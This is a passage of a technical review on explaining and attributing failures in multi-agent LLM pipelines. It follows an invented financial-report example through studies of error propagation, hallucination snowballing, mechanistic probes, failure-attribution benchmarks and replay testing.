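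The engineer could explain every output accurately. Each fetching model returned the latest closed figure. The ratio model divided 44 by 32. Feature attribution might show that the writing model used "comfortably" because the ratio was 1.4, and that the checking model approved the draft because it matched the ratio. None of these explanations reveals an error, because every model followed its instructions. The report is wrong because the pipeline combined figures from two dates.

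Zhu and colleagues argue that explaining each component doesn't explain the whole system. One of their three reasons is that the explanations come in different forms. A score for a word and a log entry for a database query have no common scale, so nobody can compare them to decide which mattered more. Another is that errors can affect later steps. In their example, an agent misperceives something at one step, which limits its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure at the seventh step. An explanation of the seventh step alone would miss the origin. They offer no experiment, and how often errors carry over this far would need to be measured.

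Their last reason is that a system may handle many requests simultaneously. The furniture company produces one report a quarter, but a bank might run the same pipeline for hundreds of clients at once. If one report failed, the bank's engineers would have to find the explanations that belong to it and work out whether a model made a bad decision or the system was overloaded.

Zhu and colleagues argue from this that the behaviour of the whole cannot be reduced to explanations of its parts, but the furniture example supports a weaker conclusion. Anyone who compared the two fetching models' explanations and knew that both figures went into one division would notice that the dates differed. The separate explanations lack a record of which outputs the pipeline combined and what those outputs should have had in common. A builder can record both for a fixed flow, but this is harder when agents feed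 their outputs back to each other over many rounds.

### Looking inside the models

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Its clearest successes have been on narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small open model using live websites. The model received a list of possible actions on each page, but about a third of the 2,071 actions it produced were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

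The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. The probe could often predict an error before the model had written a word. Given one invalid and one valid action, it picked out the invalid one about 80 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. A similar probe, applied as the model began to name the page element, gave the researchers a direction in which to push the activations. Pushing them that way corrected up to 85 percent of the errors and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions.

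Aghzal and colleagues still could not say why the model made these errors. Adjusting the components that seemed most involved fixed at most 8.9 percent of them. Pushing the activations lost much of its effect when the researchers changed only the format of the action list. They also had trouble finding which part of the input was responsible, because in half of the valid steps the model had already used the same element and could recover it from its history even when they corrupted the list. They conclude that current tools can detect an agent's decision and change it, but cannot explain how the model reached it. Their evidence covers one small model and one type of error.

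*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, points out that the same computation inside a model can lead to different outcomes depending on conditions outside it. Better probes would not remove this difficulty. If the accountants had closed all of September's books on time, the fetching models could have performed the same computations, sent the same queries and received the right figures. Inspecting the models would not reveal the error, because it lay in the accounting calendar.

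Aghzal and colleagues still defend research on models' internals. They argue that behavioural tests show when an agent fails but may miss rare failures, and that a monitor inside the model might catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it.

With several models, access becomes a problem too. If the furniture company runs its fetching models on its own servers and rents the writing model from a provider that keeps the weights private, it can probe only the fetching models. The provider could inspect the writing model, but it sees only what the company sends it from the rest of the pipeline. Even someone with full access to all the models would get a separate analysis of each, because these models pass text, rather than activations, to one another.

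*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes connecting such analyses in "mechanism cards", which would link a group's behaviour to components inside its models and show how information moves between agents. Nobody could complete a card for a pipeline that includes a closed model. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence, including what agents do and the traces they leave in a shared environment, as well as what researchers can find inside a model.

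### Component explanations inside a larger account

Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, also object to explaining a model as if it worked alone. They call for explanations of whole systems that "also" cover which tools the system uses, how it uses them, and how external execution traces influence its behaviour. The word "also" leaves room for explanations of individual models within a larger account. Zhu and colleagues agree that such explanations are essential for understanding single modules, and Chaduvula and colleagues keep attribution as a summary to accompany the trace. The disagreement is mostly about whether component explanations are enough.

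In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues suggest running lightweight monitoring of behaviour all the time and doing more intensive analysis, including analysis of model internals, after an incident. In their illustrative example, a hospital system's referrals to palliative care begin to drift, and investigators trace the cause to a handoff and to the weight the system gave to its memory.

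The furniture company could combine the two kinds of explanation in the same way. The record of the handoffs shows the engineer that the figures come from different dates, and she corrects the ratio to 1.1. She can then give the writing model 1.1 instead of 1.4, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it still writes "comfortably". She should repeat the test several times, since the wording can vary between runs. If the word keeps appearing, the writing model has a separate fault that correcting the dates would not fix. Researchers designed attribution methods for tests like this one, with one model, one input and one output.

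## Where do errors start, and how do they pass from model to model?

The furniture company's wrong ratio began with the wording of a database query. Errors can also start elsewhere in the pipeline, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Where the error starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Specification | The query asks for "the latest closed quarter" instead of 30 September |
| Retrieval | The fetching model copies the liabilities of a sister company |
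| Tool use | The database times out, and the software records the missing figure as zero |
| Handoff | The fetching model passes on 48 and 32 without the date of the balance sheet |
| Checking | The checking model compares the draft with the ratios but not with the accounts |

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and identified 14 kinds of failure. The latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces. About 44 percent of the failures came from the design of the system, for example when an agent ignored the task's specification or kept repeating a step. About 32 percent arose between agents, such as when one agent withheld information that another needed. The remaining 24 percent were failures of checking. Many checkers were superficial, for example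 confirming that a chess program compiled but not testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

These percentages are shares of all the failures counted, and one run can contain several failures, so the 44 percent is not the chance that a given run has a design failure. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations between small models but counted the conversations that contained each kind of failure. About 88 percent of them contained a design failure.

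The mix of errors also depends on how a system shares information. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the 14 kinds, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps a separate context. The furniture company's models are close to that case, since they share only their handoffs.

### Faults that crash and faults that don't

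In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 open-source projects and sorted them into 34 types. The largest group was 155 problems with the infrastructure around the agents, such as incompatible software versions. Another 86 faults involved reasoning and control, 67 involved context and memory, and 62 involved tools and integration. The paper does not account for the remaining 15.

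The most common root cause, behind 101 faults, was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format the next one required. Language models write loosely structured text, but ordinary software needs fixed fields. In one project, for example, the software built web addresses for research papers from unvalidated identifiers, and the addresses were invalid.

Most of the faults in the sample caused a visible failure, such as a crash or an installation that stopped halfway. Only 24 appeared as odd agent behaviour, which often happens without a crash. The sample probably understates silent errors, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. One of the 145 developers whom Shah and colleagues surveyed complained of "cases where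 the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". The June balance sheet is an error of this kind, since every field had the right format.

Even when a failure was visible, its source was often elsewhere. A run could stop unexpectedly because of a badly executed step or a failed call to a language model, and the symptom alone did not show which.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many recorded steps an error passed through before it became visible in 95 failed runs. The median was five, with a range of two to eight. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one collection of failed runs, invented facts became visible after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, although there were only ten misread observations. The user would have received a wrong answer in 72 of the 95 runs and no answer in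 the other 23. Because every run failed, these figures can't show how often agents catch an error along the way.

Later agents may not check the work of earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability because its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

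### The hallucination snowball

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed individual false figures through a pipeline much like the furniture company's. A researcher model extracts figures from companies' official filings, an analyst model computes changes and ratios, and a writer model turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. A reviewer model then checks the text for consistency, without access to the filings.

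The pipeline worked on 140 financial questions. As soon as the researcher had finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It moved amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar distinguish four states that such an error passes through, which they illustrate with Boeing's cost of goods sold:

1. **Raw fact.** The researcher's output gives the cost as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion.
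2. **Derived figure.** The analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 percent.
3. **Narrative.** The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain problems.
4. **Invisible error.** The reviewer approves the text because nothing in it contradicts anything else.

Anyone with the filing can find an error in the raw fact by looking it up. To find an error in the 8.3 percent, they would also have to work out which two figures the analyst compared. To find one in the narrative's remark about supply chains, a reader would first have to realise that the remark depends on a figure.

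Singh and Pawar used two detectors to look for the altered figures in each model's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the correct figures, so it could judge only whether a claim was plausible. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
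| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's rate fell 11.6 points between the researcher and the analyst, which turned raw figures into calculations. It fell another 7.2 points when the writer turned the calculations into prose, and 2.3 points at the reviewer, which changed little.

A better auditor catches more errors. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four other models, detection rates ranged from 51.4 percent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 percent for Qwen3.5. All four found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts. A model without the source can notice an absurd figure, but it cannot recognise a false one that is as plausible as the true one. The furniture company's €48 million was plausible because it had been the correct figure three months earlier.

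Neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 percent) in the final reports. The writer may have left some of these false figures out, but Singh and Pawar describe all 82 errors as surviving undetected, and the published rates do not separate the two cases. Omission seems to be common. When Singh and Pawar ran a similar pipeline without any checks on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7 percent of the altered figures were still in the final reports.

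### What the escape probabilities measure

The Gemini pipeline also provides the numbers for their mathematical model of how errors spread. In one version of it, a program at each of the three handoffs compared the figures with the correct values and told the next model which ones to replace. The share of errors that such a check misses is its escape probability. It was 24.6 percent between researcher and analyst, 48.3 percent between analyst and writer, and 89.3 percent between writer and reviewer. Singh and Pawar multiply the three to predict how many errors get through:

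0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The prediction was that 10.6 percent of the errors would remain in the final reports, but 16.2 percent did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can keep the program from finding a number.

A more basic problem is that the calculation is valid only if each later percentage refers to the errors that earlier checks missed, and the published figures suggest that all three refer to the full 346. The first check, which ran after the researcher, flagged 261 errors (75.4 percent). All three checks together flagged 266, so the later two found only five of the 85 that the first had missed. No check flagged the other 80 (23.1 percent), which is more than twice the prediction. Because the same program ran all three checks, the later ones mostly flagged errors it had already found.

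The 89.3 percent is a share of all 346 original errors, but only about a quarter of them were still in the writer's text, because the earlier checks and the models themselves had removed the rest. It therefore doesn't show, as Singh and Pawar conclude, that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. The check after the writer flagged 10.7 percent of the 346, which is a little over 40 percent of those that remained. Of the errors remaining at their own stages, the check after the researcher flagged 78 percent and the one after the analyst 74 percent. Errors do become harder to find in prose, but the escape probabilities make the change look much larger than it is.

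The table sets out what each figure counts. All are shares of the same 346 errors.

| Share | Errors it counts | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | Predicted to pass all three handoff checks | Gemini, checks at handoffs |
| 16.2% | Still in the final reports | Gemini, checks at handoffs |
| 23.1% | Flagged by none of the handoff checks | Gemini, checks at handoffs |
| 23.7% | Found by neither detector in the final reports | GPT-4o-mini, no checks |
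| 58.4% | Still in the final reports | Gemini, one check at the end |
| 60.7% | Still in the final reports | Gemini, no checks |

The 10.6 and 23.7 percent figures can't be used to check each other because they come from different pipelines and measure different things. One is the predicted share of errors that pass a series of checks, and the other is the observed share that a pair of detectors missed.

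### Where to spend checking effort

The most useful comparison in the table is between 16.2 and 58.4 percent. Singh and Pawar used the same checking program for both and changed where it ran. When it ran at the handoffs, 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the altered figures, compared with 28 when it ran once at the end.

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no model came after the final check to correct the errors it found, so the comparison mixes the effect of checking early with the effect of being able to make corrections. A fairer comparison would send the finished report back to the writer with the correct figures. The furniture company's checking model can already return a draft this way.

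There is still a good case for checking early. The check after the researcher found 261 of the 266 errors that any check found, and it was also the easiest to do, because the figures were still in the same form as in the filing. If the furniture company can run only one check, it should compare the fetching model's figures with the ledger before anything else happens to them.

However, the program inserted every error before the analyst began work, so the experiment did not test whether later checks catch mistakes by the analyst or the writer. It therefore does not show that those checks are a waste of money. No check of the fetched figures would catch the writing model describing an accurate ratio of 1.1 as "comfortable".

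The early check also has to cover dates, since €48 million does appear in the company's accounts.

Handoff checks also had a drawback. A model that rated the reports for internal consistency gave them 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports with a check at the end. The checks were accurate, with one false alarm in 266 interventions, but in 87 cases the next model removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The rating probably overstates the harm, because the model that gave it did not have the correct figures and could reward a fluent report built on a false one. A finance director might well prefer a gap to a false figure, provided someone points out the gap.

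### When later models improve an answer

Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased as an answer passed from model to model. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts and had a language model judge them. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning fewer unsupported claims.

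In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first answer to 0.272 after the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed claims from one answer to the next. Models corrected 35.2 percent of them, weakened 19.4 percent and deleted 11.4 percent. They left 21.3 percent as wrong as before and made 7.3 percent worse. In a further 3.8 percent of cases, a model distorted or removed a true claim.

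Deletion helps explain why factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An answer can contain fewer unsupported claims simply because it contains fewer claims. In both of the paper's comparisons with other methods, a model that could retrieve documents gave the most accurate answers.

Part of the improvement reflects which model came last. The published averages imply that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama 3 70B always wrote the last one in the chains of three. Another test, which tried all six orders, helps to distinguish the effect of chaining from the effect of the last model. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote the first answer, so it seems to have done better when it had earlier answers to revise. Its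 accuracy was about 0.79 in the last position, nearly the same as in the first. Chaining therefore probably helps with this kind of task, but by less than the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 suggests.

### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, the number of altered figures also fell between the researcher and the final report. Those that remained became harder to find, but Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure this difficulty.

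The models in the two studies also had different jobs. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every model did the same job and saw the same question. A model that read a false claim about photosynthesis could correct it from what it had learned in training. No model has learned the furniture company's September liabilities in training, and the writing model never sees the accounts, so it can rephrase a false ratio or leave it out, but it can't work out the correct one.

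Even on a single chain, the two ways of measuring could give opposite results. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, four of them false, and the next model deletes two of the false ones. The share of false claims falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, an improvement by the measure in *Hallucination Cascade*. But if one of the two remaining false claims is the current ratio, a study that tracked that ratio would record a failure. The supplier deciding whether to send more oak would also see this as a failure.

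To find out what makes the difference, researchers could put the same models, documents and errors through four versions of a pipeline:

| | Every model sees the source | Later models see only the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every model revises the same text | Version A | Version B |
| Models calculate, write and review in turn | Version C | Version D |

If errors become harder to detect in B and D but not in A and C, the cause is the loss of the source. If they become harder to detect in C and D, the cause is the change of form from figure to calculation to prose. Researchers would have to rotate the models through the positions, so that no model is always last, and insert errors at every stage. For each error, they would record whether the final text corrects it, omits it or still contains it, and whether a detector with a fixed set of documents can find it. *Hallucination Cascade* announces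 runs with inserted errors but gives no separate results for them.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a program inserts a small error, such as a wrong date or quantity, at an assigned place in a multi-agent system, and a separate judge compares the final answer with a reference answer. The judge is told to ignore a wrong answer that the text mentions only to reject it.

Without such an instruction, the measurement can go wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and some of them received false facts. The original judge had penalised agents for reporting a teammate's error. By that standard, a checking model that wrote "The figure of €48 million is from June, not September" would count as a source of errors.

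### Errors that leave the route unchanged

Both studies of hallucinations look at what the models wrote. An error can also change what a pipeline does, by causing it to call another tool, repeat a step or stop early. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compared 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, images or sound files. In each pair, one run received clean information and the other received a damaged version, such as a table with swapped columns or a document with a changed number.

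They reduced each trace to its sequence of events, such as which agent ran and which tool it called, and ignored the wording. They then measured the distance between the two sequences:

d = (smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

A distance of 0 means both runs took the same route. The furniture company's normal route has four events: fetch, calculate, write and check. If the ratio model rejected a figure and the pipeline had to fetch and calculate again, the route would have six events, and the distance would be 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. In the autumn run with the June balance sheet, every model did its usual job in the usual order, so the distance was 0.

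The pairs fell into four groups.

| | Same final answer as the clean run | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different route | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Same or nearly the same route | 4.5% | 15.3% |

In 40.3 percent of runs, the pipeline took a detour but reached the same answer as in the clean run, so a test that scores only final answers would miss the disturbance. In one of these runs, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells made the pipeline take nine steps instead of three. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but the clean run's answer could itself have been wrong.

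The 15.3 percent are more dangerous. In one such run, a watermark on an image led the system to leave some fractions out of a list, although it called the same agents and tools as before. Many safeguards in current frameworks check for failed tool calls, repeated attempts or rising costs, and Mazhar and colleagues point out that these runs trigger none of them. They typically cost the same as a clean run, whereas the detours that recovered typically used one and a half times as much text. A cost limit could therefore stop a run that was about to recover, but allow the run with the missing fractions to finish.

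The exact shares depend on the system, as Mazhar and colleagues acknowledge. With GPT-5-mini, 48.6 percent of runs took a detour and recovered, compared with 35.4 percent with Llama 3.1 70B. Chance variation probably explains little of this difference, since repeated clean runs of the same task differed by an average distance of only 0.05.

A company that uses a pipeline also lacks the clean copy of a run that made this measurement possible. The furniture company, for example, has none to compare with its real autumn run. Even if it did, the point at which the two routes first differ would show when the damage took effect, but not what caused it.

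### What the explanation has to bring forward

If errors are easiest to see in the raw figures, an explanation of the finished report has to include those figures in the form in which they entered the pipeline. A summary by the writing or checking model cannot do this reliably, because neither model received the accounts. For the sentence "The company can comfortably meet its short-term debts", the finance director would need at least the following:

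- **The source:** current assets of €48 million and current liabilities of €32 million, from the balance sheet of 30 June.
- **The request:** figures for the quarter that ended on 30 September.
- **The changes of form:** 48 divided by 32 gave 1.5, and the writing model described 1.5 as "comfortably".
- **The checks:** the checking model compared the draft with the ratios, and nothing in the pipeline compared the figures with the ledger.

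The entry on checks has to state what each check compared, because "checked" could refer to either comparison. It also has to record what happened after a check found a problem. In the 87 cases where Singh and Pawar's models dropped a false figure without replacing it, a note that the check had "corrected" the report would have been untrue. The explanation also has to include deletions. If a model had removed a warning about unsold furniture from an earlier draft, nobody could tell from the final one.

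The list is short because it traces only one sentence back to its figures. A full report might contain fifty such sentences, and most readers would not want a list for each.

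## Can the model and step that caused a failure be identified?

The furniture company's engineer can trace the ratio of 1.5 back to the June balance sheet, but she still has to decide what to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the model and the step that caused a run to fail. Researchers define "caused" in two main ways, and which model counts as the cause of a given failure can depend on the definition.

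### Two definitions of the decisive step

Who&When, a benchmark released in May 2025, bases its definition on a correction. Suppose someone replaced one agent's action with a correct one and let the run continue from there. If the run would then succeed, the original action was a decisive error. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

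i* = min { i : Ω(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 1 }

Here τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run with step i corrected, Ω is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and i* is the decisive step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : Ω(τ≤ₜ ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every possible continuation τ′ }

The term τ≤ₜ is the run up to and including step t, and ⊕ joins a continuation to it. Under this definition, a mistake is not decisive while a later agent is still responsible for catching it. In one example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to detect it, so the verifier's step is the decisive one. *AgentRx* (2026), a benchmark of 170 failed runs, uses a similar idea, the "first unrecoverable critical failure".

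The definitions agree on the autumn report if the checking model has no access to the accounts. Under both, the decisive step is the fetching model's query, because a correct query would have prevented the failure and no later model could correct the report once June's figures had been returned. The definitions disagree if the checking model has the accounts and approves the draft anyway. The decisive step is still the fetching model's query under the Who&When definition, because a correct query would still have prevented the failure. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it is the checking model's approval, because the report could have been corrected until then.

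### A report with two errors

Suppose the ratio model also makes its own mistake. It divides the operating profit of €7.2 million by €80 million instead of €90 million, and reports a margin of 9 percent instead of 8. Neither error caused the other, and the report succeeds only if both ratios are right.

| Errors in the run | Can the checking model see the accounts? | Earliest correction that rescues the report | Earliest point of no return |
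|---|---|---|---|
| June figures | No | Fetching model | Fetching model |
| June figures | Yes, but it approves the draft | Fetching model | Checking model |
| June figures and wrong margin | No | None | Fetching model |
| June figures and wrong margin | Yes, but it approves the draft | Checking model | Checking model |

With two errors and no access to the accounts, the Who&When definition identifies no decisive step. Correcting only the query leaves the margin at 9 percent, and correcting only the margin leaves the current ratio at 1.5. If "correcting" a step can mean replacing its output with whatever would save the report, the ratio model's step is decisive, because that model could have passed on 1.1 and 8 percent. But it would have had to guess the 1.1, since it never saw September's figures.

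Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the fetching model caused the failure, but knowing this doesn't help the engineer much. If she repairs the query and runs the pipeline again, the report will still be wrong, because the definition doesn't pick out the margin error, which came after the point of no return. The phrase "every possible continuation" is also a problem, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the writing model could write 1.1 by accident. Taken literally, the phrase means that failure is hardly ever inevitable until the last step.

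Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace inevitability with probability. They write V(hₜ) for the chance that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t, and give each step a share of the loss:

ρₜ = [ V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) ] ÷ V(h₀)

On a failed run, the shares add up to 1. Suppose the checking model has the accounts and catches some errors. The chance of a correct report might start at 80 percent, fall to 40 after the fetching model returns the June figures and to 20 after the ratio model gives the wrong margin, stay at 20 while the writing model works, and drop to zero when the checking model approves the report. The fetching model would then account for half the loss, and the ratio and checking models for a quarter each. This is closer to an engineer's description of the run than a single name would be. If the checking model has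 no accounts, the method still misses the margin error, because the chance of a correct report is already zero when the ratio model starts.

### Asking a model to read the log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 come from teams that a program assembled. The tasks mostly involve finding information and reasoning over several steps. Experts read each log and discussed it over several rounds until they agreed on which agent and step caused the failure, and why. Each label rests on their judgement of what would have happened after a correction, because they did not rerun the systems to check.

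The original experiments tried three ways of giving a log to a language model:

- **All at once:** the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops when it reaches a step it considers decisive.
- **Binary search:** the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then half of that half, until one step remains.

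At best, the methods identified the agent that caused a failure 53.5 percent of the time and the step 14.2 percent of the time. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, and reading step by step worked best for finding the step. In a comparison by Liao and colleagues, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing (19.1 percent) in the program-assembled teams.

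This approach needs only a stored log and one or more model calls. When it is wrong, it typically picks the step where the failure became visible. In one of the synthetic test runs in *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026), a coding agent typed one equals sign where it needed two. A reviewer approved the code, which crashed two steps after the typing error. GPT-4 named the crash as the cause.

Results on Who&When have since improved a good deal. The table gives the figures Liao and colleagues report for their own method, then those Chen and colleagues report on TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems.

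| Benchmark | Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed system | Outputs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, program-assembled teams | Outputs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace, the correct answer and partial reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

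Liao and colleagues' method, which does more than read the log, finds about 45 percent of the decisive steps across all of Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) had three models only read the logs, step by step, and they found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of runs and came within three steps in about 60 percent. In a long run, that may be close enough for an engineer who would read the neighbouring messages anyway, but it doesn't narrow the search in the furniture company's pipeline, which has only four steps.

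### What changes when the inputs are visible

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but leave out much of what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When from such logs. TraceElephant records each agent's instructions, the messages and context it received, its tool calls, and the system's design.

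In the table, step accuracy rises from 17 to 30 percent, or 13 more correct answers per hundred failures. Chen and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 76 percent, which is relative to the original 17 percent. Agent accuracy rises less, perhaps because the outputs alone often show roughly which agent was performing poorly.

Finding the error in the quarterly report requires seeing the fetching model's input as well as its outputs. The outputs, €48 million and €32 million, are wrong only because the input was a request for third-quarter figures.

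Even with a full trace, early errors are hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found 52 percent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 percent of those in the first third. Early mistakes were often poor plans that looked reasonable until a later step failed.

Companies also often lack the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. The engineer investigating the autumn report might lack the answer if a supplier had complained before anyone worked out September's ratio.

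### Finding every error in a run

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a different task, finding and classifying every error in a run. The benchmark contains 148 traces of agents searching for information or repairing software. The traces consist of 1,987 spans, which are logged operations such as model calls or tool calls. Four annotators with experience in software and debugging marked 841 errors in 575 of these spans.

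TRAIL's error categories cover reasoning, planning and execution, and include invented tool results, unsuitable tool choices and rejected requests to outside services. Some of the errors are minor, such as one run in which an agent printed more text than its instructions allowed. A good score on TRAIL therefore shows that a model can list a run's faults thoroughly, but not that it can identify which of them made the run fail.

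The main measure, joint accuracy, is the share of errors for which a model finds both the right span and the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the original tests, with 11 percent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) simplified the task to finding one marked step in each of 143 TRAIL traces. A GPT-4o judge came within two steps of the marked step in 18 percent of the traces but never found the exact step.

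Newer systems do better. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker called Sauron that retrieves short passages from a trace, makes a claim about them, and has a separate component compare the claim with its source. It beat TRAIL's judge on all three of the benchmark's measures. In another test, Sauron detected 97 percent of the faults that the researchers had inserted into runs and raised a false alarm on 2 percent of the clean runs. This test is easier because a checker can detect that something is wrong with a run without finding every error in it.

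### How far the labels can be trusted

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and experts do not always agree on the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert considered a cause of the failure, only 16.2 percent were flagged by all three, and more than half were flagged by only one. One reason was that the experts had different ideas of a good strategy. If one expects an agent to search the web and another accepts it writing code first, they will place the failure at different steps.

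According to In and colleagues, many failures have no single correct attribution, and models scored badly on Who&When because the benchmark recognised only one. They instead ask models for several answers and rank the steps by how often each comes up. All the models they tested ranked the steps much better than chance, but this is an easier task than naming one step, so the results don't show that the benchmark was the main reason for the earlier low scores. The experts could also flag as many steps as they liked, whereas TraceElephant's three annotators had to choose one decisive step. Those annotators agreed fairly well before any discussion, with a score of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

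Researchers can also get labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, inserts one error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases in which the inserted error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, whose correct labels are known because the researchers inserted the errors.

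These labels satisfy the Who&When definition almost by construction, but they exclude its hardest cases, because inserting one error into a successful run cannot produce a run that fails from two independent errors. Part of the benchmark has also become easy: *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated", and tested only on 1,750 text-only multi-agent runs.

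Researchers can also train models on failures made this way. *AgenTracer* used replays and inserted faults to train a small model that outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 percent on Who&When.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. The engineer restores the pipeline to the moment before the suspect step, changes that step, and runs the later models again. If she replaces "the latest closed quarter" with "30 September" and the report comes out right, she has evidence that the wording mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about what in an agent's history caused a failure should rest on such a test, or on a method that such tests have validated. A judge reading a finished log can't tell an event that caused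 the failure from one that merely came before it.

TraceElephant's replay method works in four steps:

1. A model reads the full trace and proposes up to three suspect steps, along with what each should have produced.
2. The software replays the run as far as one of these steps.
3. It changes the input to that step so as to steer the agent away from the mistake.
4. It watches the next three steps to see whether the agent now behaves as expected.

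This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or about seven more of the 220 failures. Chen and colleagues stop each rerun after three steps, partly because longer reruns pick up more random variation. They therefore test whether the change improves the agent's behaviour within those steps, but not whether it would have made the run succeed, which both definitions require.

Shen and colleagues did let the runs finish. They took 47 failed attempts by a coding agent at real software repairs, repeated each attempt's recorded commands in a fresh environment, and compared every result with the original. They then restarted the agent from many points in each attempt and used the software's own tests to see how often it succeeded. Each failure took 331 restarts on average.

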